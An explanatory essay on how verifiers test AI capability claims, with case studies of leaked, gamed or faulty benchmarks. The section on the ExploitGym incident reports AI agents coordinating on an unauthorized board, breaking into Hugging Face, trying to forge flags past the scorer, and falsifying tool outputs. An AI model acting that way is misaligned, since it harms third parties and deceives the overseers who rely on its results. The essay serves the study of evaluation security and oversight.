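Live forecasting benchmarks apply the same principle to public events. The organizers might ask whether a country's inflation rate will exceed 3% next March. They record each AI system's probability before anyone knows the official figure, and anyone can check the answer afterwards.

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 50%, and one system forecasts 50% while another forecasts 60%. On average, they will score 0.25 and 0.26. That difference reaches twice its standard error after about 400 independent questions. Many questions in a real benchmark depend on the same election, war or market, so 400 of them may provide much less evidence than 400 independent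 ones.

The organizers also need to compare systems on the same questions. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can become well calibrated without knowing anything about the events, but a system that does this will lose to an informed one. If the systems can search the web, the comparison should include prediction markets, where people bet on such events. Otherwise a system could do well by copying the market price.

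Such a benchmark can only test claims that can be checked against a public source within a reasonable time. It can test an AI's forecast of next month's inflation, but not its claim about what inflation would have been under another policy. An AI that could influence markets or public opinion might also help cause the outcome it predicted.

### Cost, delay and range

| Test | Main cost | Delay | Claims it can test | Main weakness |
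|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static holdout | Collecting one sample | Almost none | A score on one distribution | The proposer may already know the cases or learn them from repeated scores |
| Newly written tasks | Expert work on every new set | The time needed to write them | A score on tasks of the same kind | Difficulty changes, and published tasks enter later training data |
| CASP | Laboratory experiments, plus organizers and assessors | Months | The shapes of proteins that laboratories can determine | Few targets, and not chosen at random |
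| Live forecasting | Writing questions and recording answers | Days to years | Public events that will be settled soon | Many questions depend on the same events |

The laboratories that supply CASP's targets do the experiments for their own research, so the contest gets most of its answers for free. A verifier that had to commission a hundred structures would pay far more than it would for a holdout set of photographs. It would also have to wait months for results. According to CASP (2026), the organizers released sequences for the current round from May through August 2026, closed the prediction season on September 11, and plan to publish the results on November 29.

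A static holdout gives a far more precise estimate than a blind contest for the same effort. With 10,000 cases, the margin of error for a claim fixed in advance is 1.4 percentage points. CASP, which has about 100 targets every two years, would need about two centuries to collect that many. Blind contests therefore suit claims of large improvements, such as AlphaFold2's in 2020, and claims where a verifier cannot otherwise rule out that the AI has seen the answers.

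A verifier can use both kinds of test in sequence. The AI could first develop its method against a static holdout that returns limited feedback, as entrants do with the public part of a Kaggle test set. The verifier would then test only the final version on the few new experiments or future events available. With so few fresh tests, the verifier could keep the correction for multiple claims small.

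## Cases in which the test data leaked, was attacked or was wrong

The theorems on holdouts assume that the proposer learns about the test data only through the answers the verifier counts, and that the scorer marks answers correctly. In each case below, at least one assumption failed, usually for an ordinary reason such as an unenforced rule, a commercial contract or a badly written test.

### Baidu and the ImageNet query limit

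The organizers of the ImageNet challenge kept the test labels on a server, which scored entries and allowed each team two submissions a week. On June 2, 2015, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions since late November, more than 40 of them in five days in March. The limit allowed about 48 over the whole period.

The labels never leaked, but the query limit failed because the team could open more accounts. Blum and Hardt's simplest version of the Ladder depends on the same rule against multiple accounts.

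According to The Register (2015), Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. ImageNet's organizers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar entries and use test results to choose its research direction. Luck alone would have added only about 0.03 percentage points from the extra submissions, compared with Baidu's lead of 0.22 points over Google. On a test set of 100,000 images, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good entries would therefore look about 0.18 points better than it really was, compared with 0.15 points for the best of the 48 permitted entries.

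Adaptive use of the test scores could have added more. The attack that mixes two classifiers would gain about a quarter of a point from 200 exact scores if the classifiers disagreed on 3% of the images. There is no evidence that Baidu's team tried this, but nobody could tell from the scores how much of its lead was real. ImageNet's organizers ruled that the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams.

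The organizers themselves had noticed the irregularities on May 14. They asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months, and ImageNet promised to monitor the server more closely. Closer monitoring makes multiple accounts easier to notice but doesn't prevent them. The team apologized for exceeding the limit. Baidu held its own inquiry and dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that "we didn't break any rules".

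### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Baidu's team faced an independent verifier, but OpenAI owned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems used to test its own models and those of other companies. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI soon claimed that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems.

In early 2025, after questions from contributors and the public, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained OpenAI's role in the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the sponsorship, and many contributing mathematicians had not known about it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician,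 Elliot Glazer, as confirming that OpenAI had tested o3 in-house and that Epoch AI had not yet verified o3's 25% score.

OpenAI made the claim, held the test data and ran the test, so outsiders could not count how often it had consulted the problems. If ten versions of a model each had a true score of 25% on 250 problems, for example, and their errors were independent, reporting only the best result would overstate the score by about 4 points. Epoch AI did not accuse OpenAI of training on the solutions, and OpenAI's access doesn't prove misuse.

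To address this, Epoch AI decided to withhold the solutions to the other 50 problems, which it was still finalizing when it published the explanation. This lets it run a test whose answers no AI developer has, but the test is not very precise. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points, so only a large drop from the score on the other 250 would be convincing evidence of a leak. OpenAI would also receive the statements of the 50 problems, which reveal the topics the test covers and let anyone who can solve the problems work out the answers.

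### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the test they were taking. OpenAI was measuring how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

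METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the behavior of a group of AI agents with help from Redwood Research, another safety organization. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13.

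Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

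An OpenAI team had already seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet in late May. OpenAI reports that on June 27 responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded to some of them sooner.

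### What the agents were looking for

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a forged result look legitimate, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked.

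METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though most showed some interest in both. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI's account instead calls the search for solutions a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters for repairing a test because a verifier can write new questions if agents steal an answer key, but new questions won't help if agents have learned to deceive the scorer and the scorer stays the same.

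The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so a forged flag would have passed. The test was unsound even before the attack, and the agents' mistaken belief was the only obstacle to using the forged flags. An agent that submitted one for each of the 898 tasks, including the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, would have scored 100%. METR did not establish what the agents eventually submitted, and many of the agents' runs ended abruptly on July 12. OpenAI says that the effort did not improve the score.

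ExploitGym also has tasks that are impossible to solve in the intended way, which its creators estimate make up 30% to 40% of the total. These tasks seem to have encouraged the misconduct, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

A verifier could plant impossible tasks, because a pass on one would reveal cheating. Luo and colleagues used flipped test labels in a similar way to detect peeking. But the agents at OpenAI rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. The verifier should therefore let the agent report that a task is broken, and reward it for doing so. OpenAI has since begun to train its models to report broken tasks.

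### What the incident did to the evidence

The agents could pool what they learned, so the feedback to all 1,200 of them belonged to a single transcript. Some agents volunteered to end their runs and submit early so that others could learn about the scorer. A limit on each agent's queries gives little protection when agents are willing to fail for the group's benefit.

The agents also interfered with the record of their actions. METR found falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All of these were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler cases. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both accounts can be true if the logs correctly recorded outputs that were themselves false. In that case, a verifier must secure the log and also make sure that the agent can't alter the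 tools whose outputs go into it.

For the investigation, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts that were too long for people to read, even though instances of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says it noted in the report any redactions that were important to the conclusions.

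After the attack, OpenAI stopped the evaluations, locked away the research model and began to isolate its test machines more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning in every evaluation where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitor with knowledge of this incident, so its performance on a different kind of attack is less certain.

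### What a wrong answer key does

Even a test kept perfectly secure can give the wrong verdict if its answer key is wrong. An error in the key reduces the test's completeness if correct answers are marked wrong, and its soundness if wrong answers are marked correct. If the key lists a single wrong answer in place of the right one, both happen, because everyone who solves the problem is marked wrong and anyone who makes the same mistake as the key's author or has seen the key is marked correct.

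Suppose a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model's true accuracy is a on every part of the test. Let s be the probability that the model gives the key's answer when the key is wrong. Its expected score is

$$(1-e)\,a+e\,s.$$

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time and never matches the key's errors scores 81%. A weaker model that is right 80% of the time but has memorized the wrong entries scores 82%, so it ranks higher. More questions of the same quality would not help, because Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the observed score is close to this expected score. But a verifier that knows an upper limit on the share of wrong entries can add that limit to its margin of error, since wrong entries can't change the score by more than their share. The effect of a bug in a proof checker may have no such limit, because a proposer who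 can exploit the bug may be able to prove anything.

### The corrections to FrontierMath

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a new version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

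For 18 months, then, a benchmark by expert mathematicians had contained far more errors than its users thought. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction and that the ranking of models changed little. If so, the errors had mostly damaged completeness, by marking good answers wrong, and had affected comparisons between models less than the scores themselves. Someone who had used the old scores to argue that a kind of problem was beyond AI might have been relying on mistakes in the answer key.

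The holdout of 50 problems could not have revealed this. It protects against a developer knowing the answers, but secret answers can still be wrong. Secrecy may even delay a correction, because fewer people can examine the problem and object.

### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI systems fix 500 real software faults, using automated tests to check each fix. People had screened the problems to remove impossible ones. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the most capable AI systems, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

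OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected fixes that worked.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, so much of the apparent slowdown could have come from the test. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. The two defects make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply a particular detail that a faulty test requires, while a model that works out its own fix may miss it and fail.

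The audit was better at finding tests that reject good fixes than tests that accept bad ones, because it covered problems that o3 often failed. Tests that accept bad fixes would more often be among the other 362 problems. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because each flaw it found helped to excuse a failure by its own model. The audit's conclusion has some outside support, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and refers to Epoch's own review.

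OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but it later audited that benchmark too and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. A verifier should therefore examine a replacement test as carefully as the original, and should check a random sample of passes as well as failures. If a verifier checks 100 random passes and finds no undeserved ones, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 3% of all passes are undeserved.

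### Who can see the test

Some ways of testing a model on hidden data reveal more to its developer than others. For this reason, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, keeps two hidden sets. It uses a semi-private set for commercial models that run on their developers' servers, and a private set for contests in which entrants submit a program that runs without internet access.

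| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet server in 2015 | Test images and its own scores | Each team using one account |
| FrontierMath, 250 problems | Problems and solutions | The developer not exploiting them |
| FrontierMath, 50 problems | Problems only | The secrecy of the solutions |
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | Puzzles sent to its servers | The developer not keeping or studying them |
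| ARC Prize, private set | Scores only | The isolation of the machines that run the entries |
| ExploitGym at OpenAI | Everything, because OpenAI ran the test | The isolation of the agents |

The private set comes closest to meeting the conditions of the theorems, but it can only be used to test models whose developers will hand over a copy. That usually rules out the leading commercial models, which attract the most attention.

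### What a developer learns by hosting its own model

If a model runs on its developer's servers, the test question must reach those servers in a form the model can read, so the developer can record both the question and the model's answer. Encryption protects the question only on its way to the servers. In a test of an agent, the developer can also see every action the agent takes and every response the test environment sends back, which may reveal much more about the scorer than a single score would.

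A developer that sees the test questions doesn't automatically learn the answer key, and it learns the score only if the verifier discloses it. Seeing the questions doesn't harm the first test either, as long as the developer fixed the model before they arrived and the model gets no outside help. But the verifier can't see what is producing the answers. A developer that recognized the test, perhaps from the account the verifier used, could pass the questions to a stronger model or to human experts.

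The risk is greater for later models. The developer could have experts solve the recorded questions, then train its next model on the solutions. If the verifier publishes a score for every version submitted, the developer could also submit hundreds of versions and use the random-label attack on the recorded questions.

Developers can promise not to store the questions, though a verifier can seldom check this. Decoy questions hide which ones count toward the score, but the developer can still record them all. The verifier could instead run the model on its own machines, or on a third party's hardware designed to hide data from the operator. With the second option, the verifier has to trust the hardware's maker and still has to confirm that the model it tests is the one the public will use.

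If none of this is possible, the verifier should assume that the developer knows every question already sent, and should use new ones for the developer's next model. Replacing the questions is easy for puzzles that a program can generate but hard for research mathematics, where one problem can take a specialist days to solve and even 50 new problems would leave a wide margin of error.
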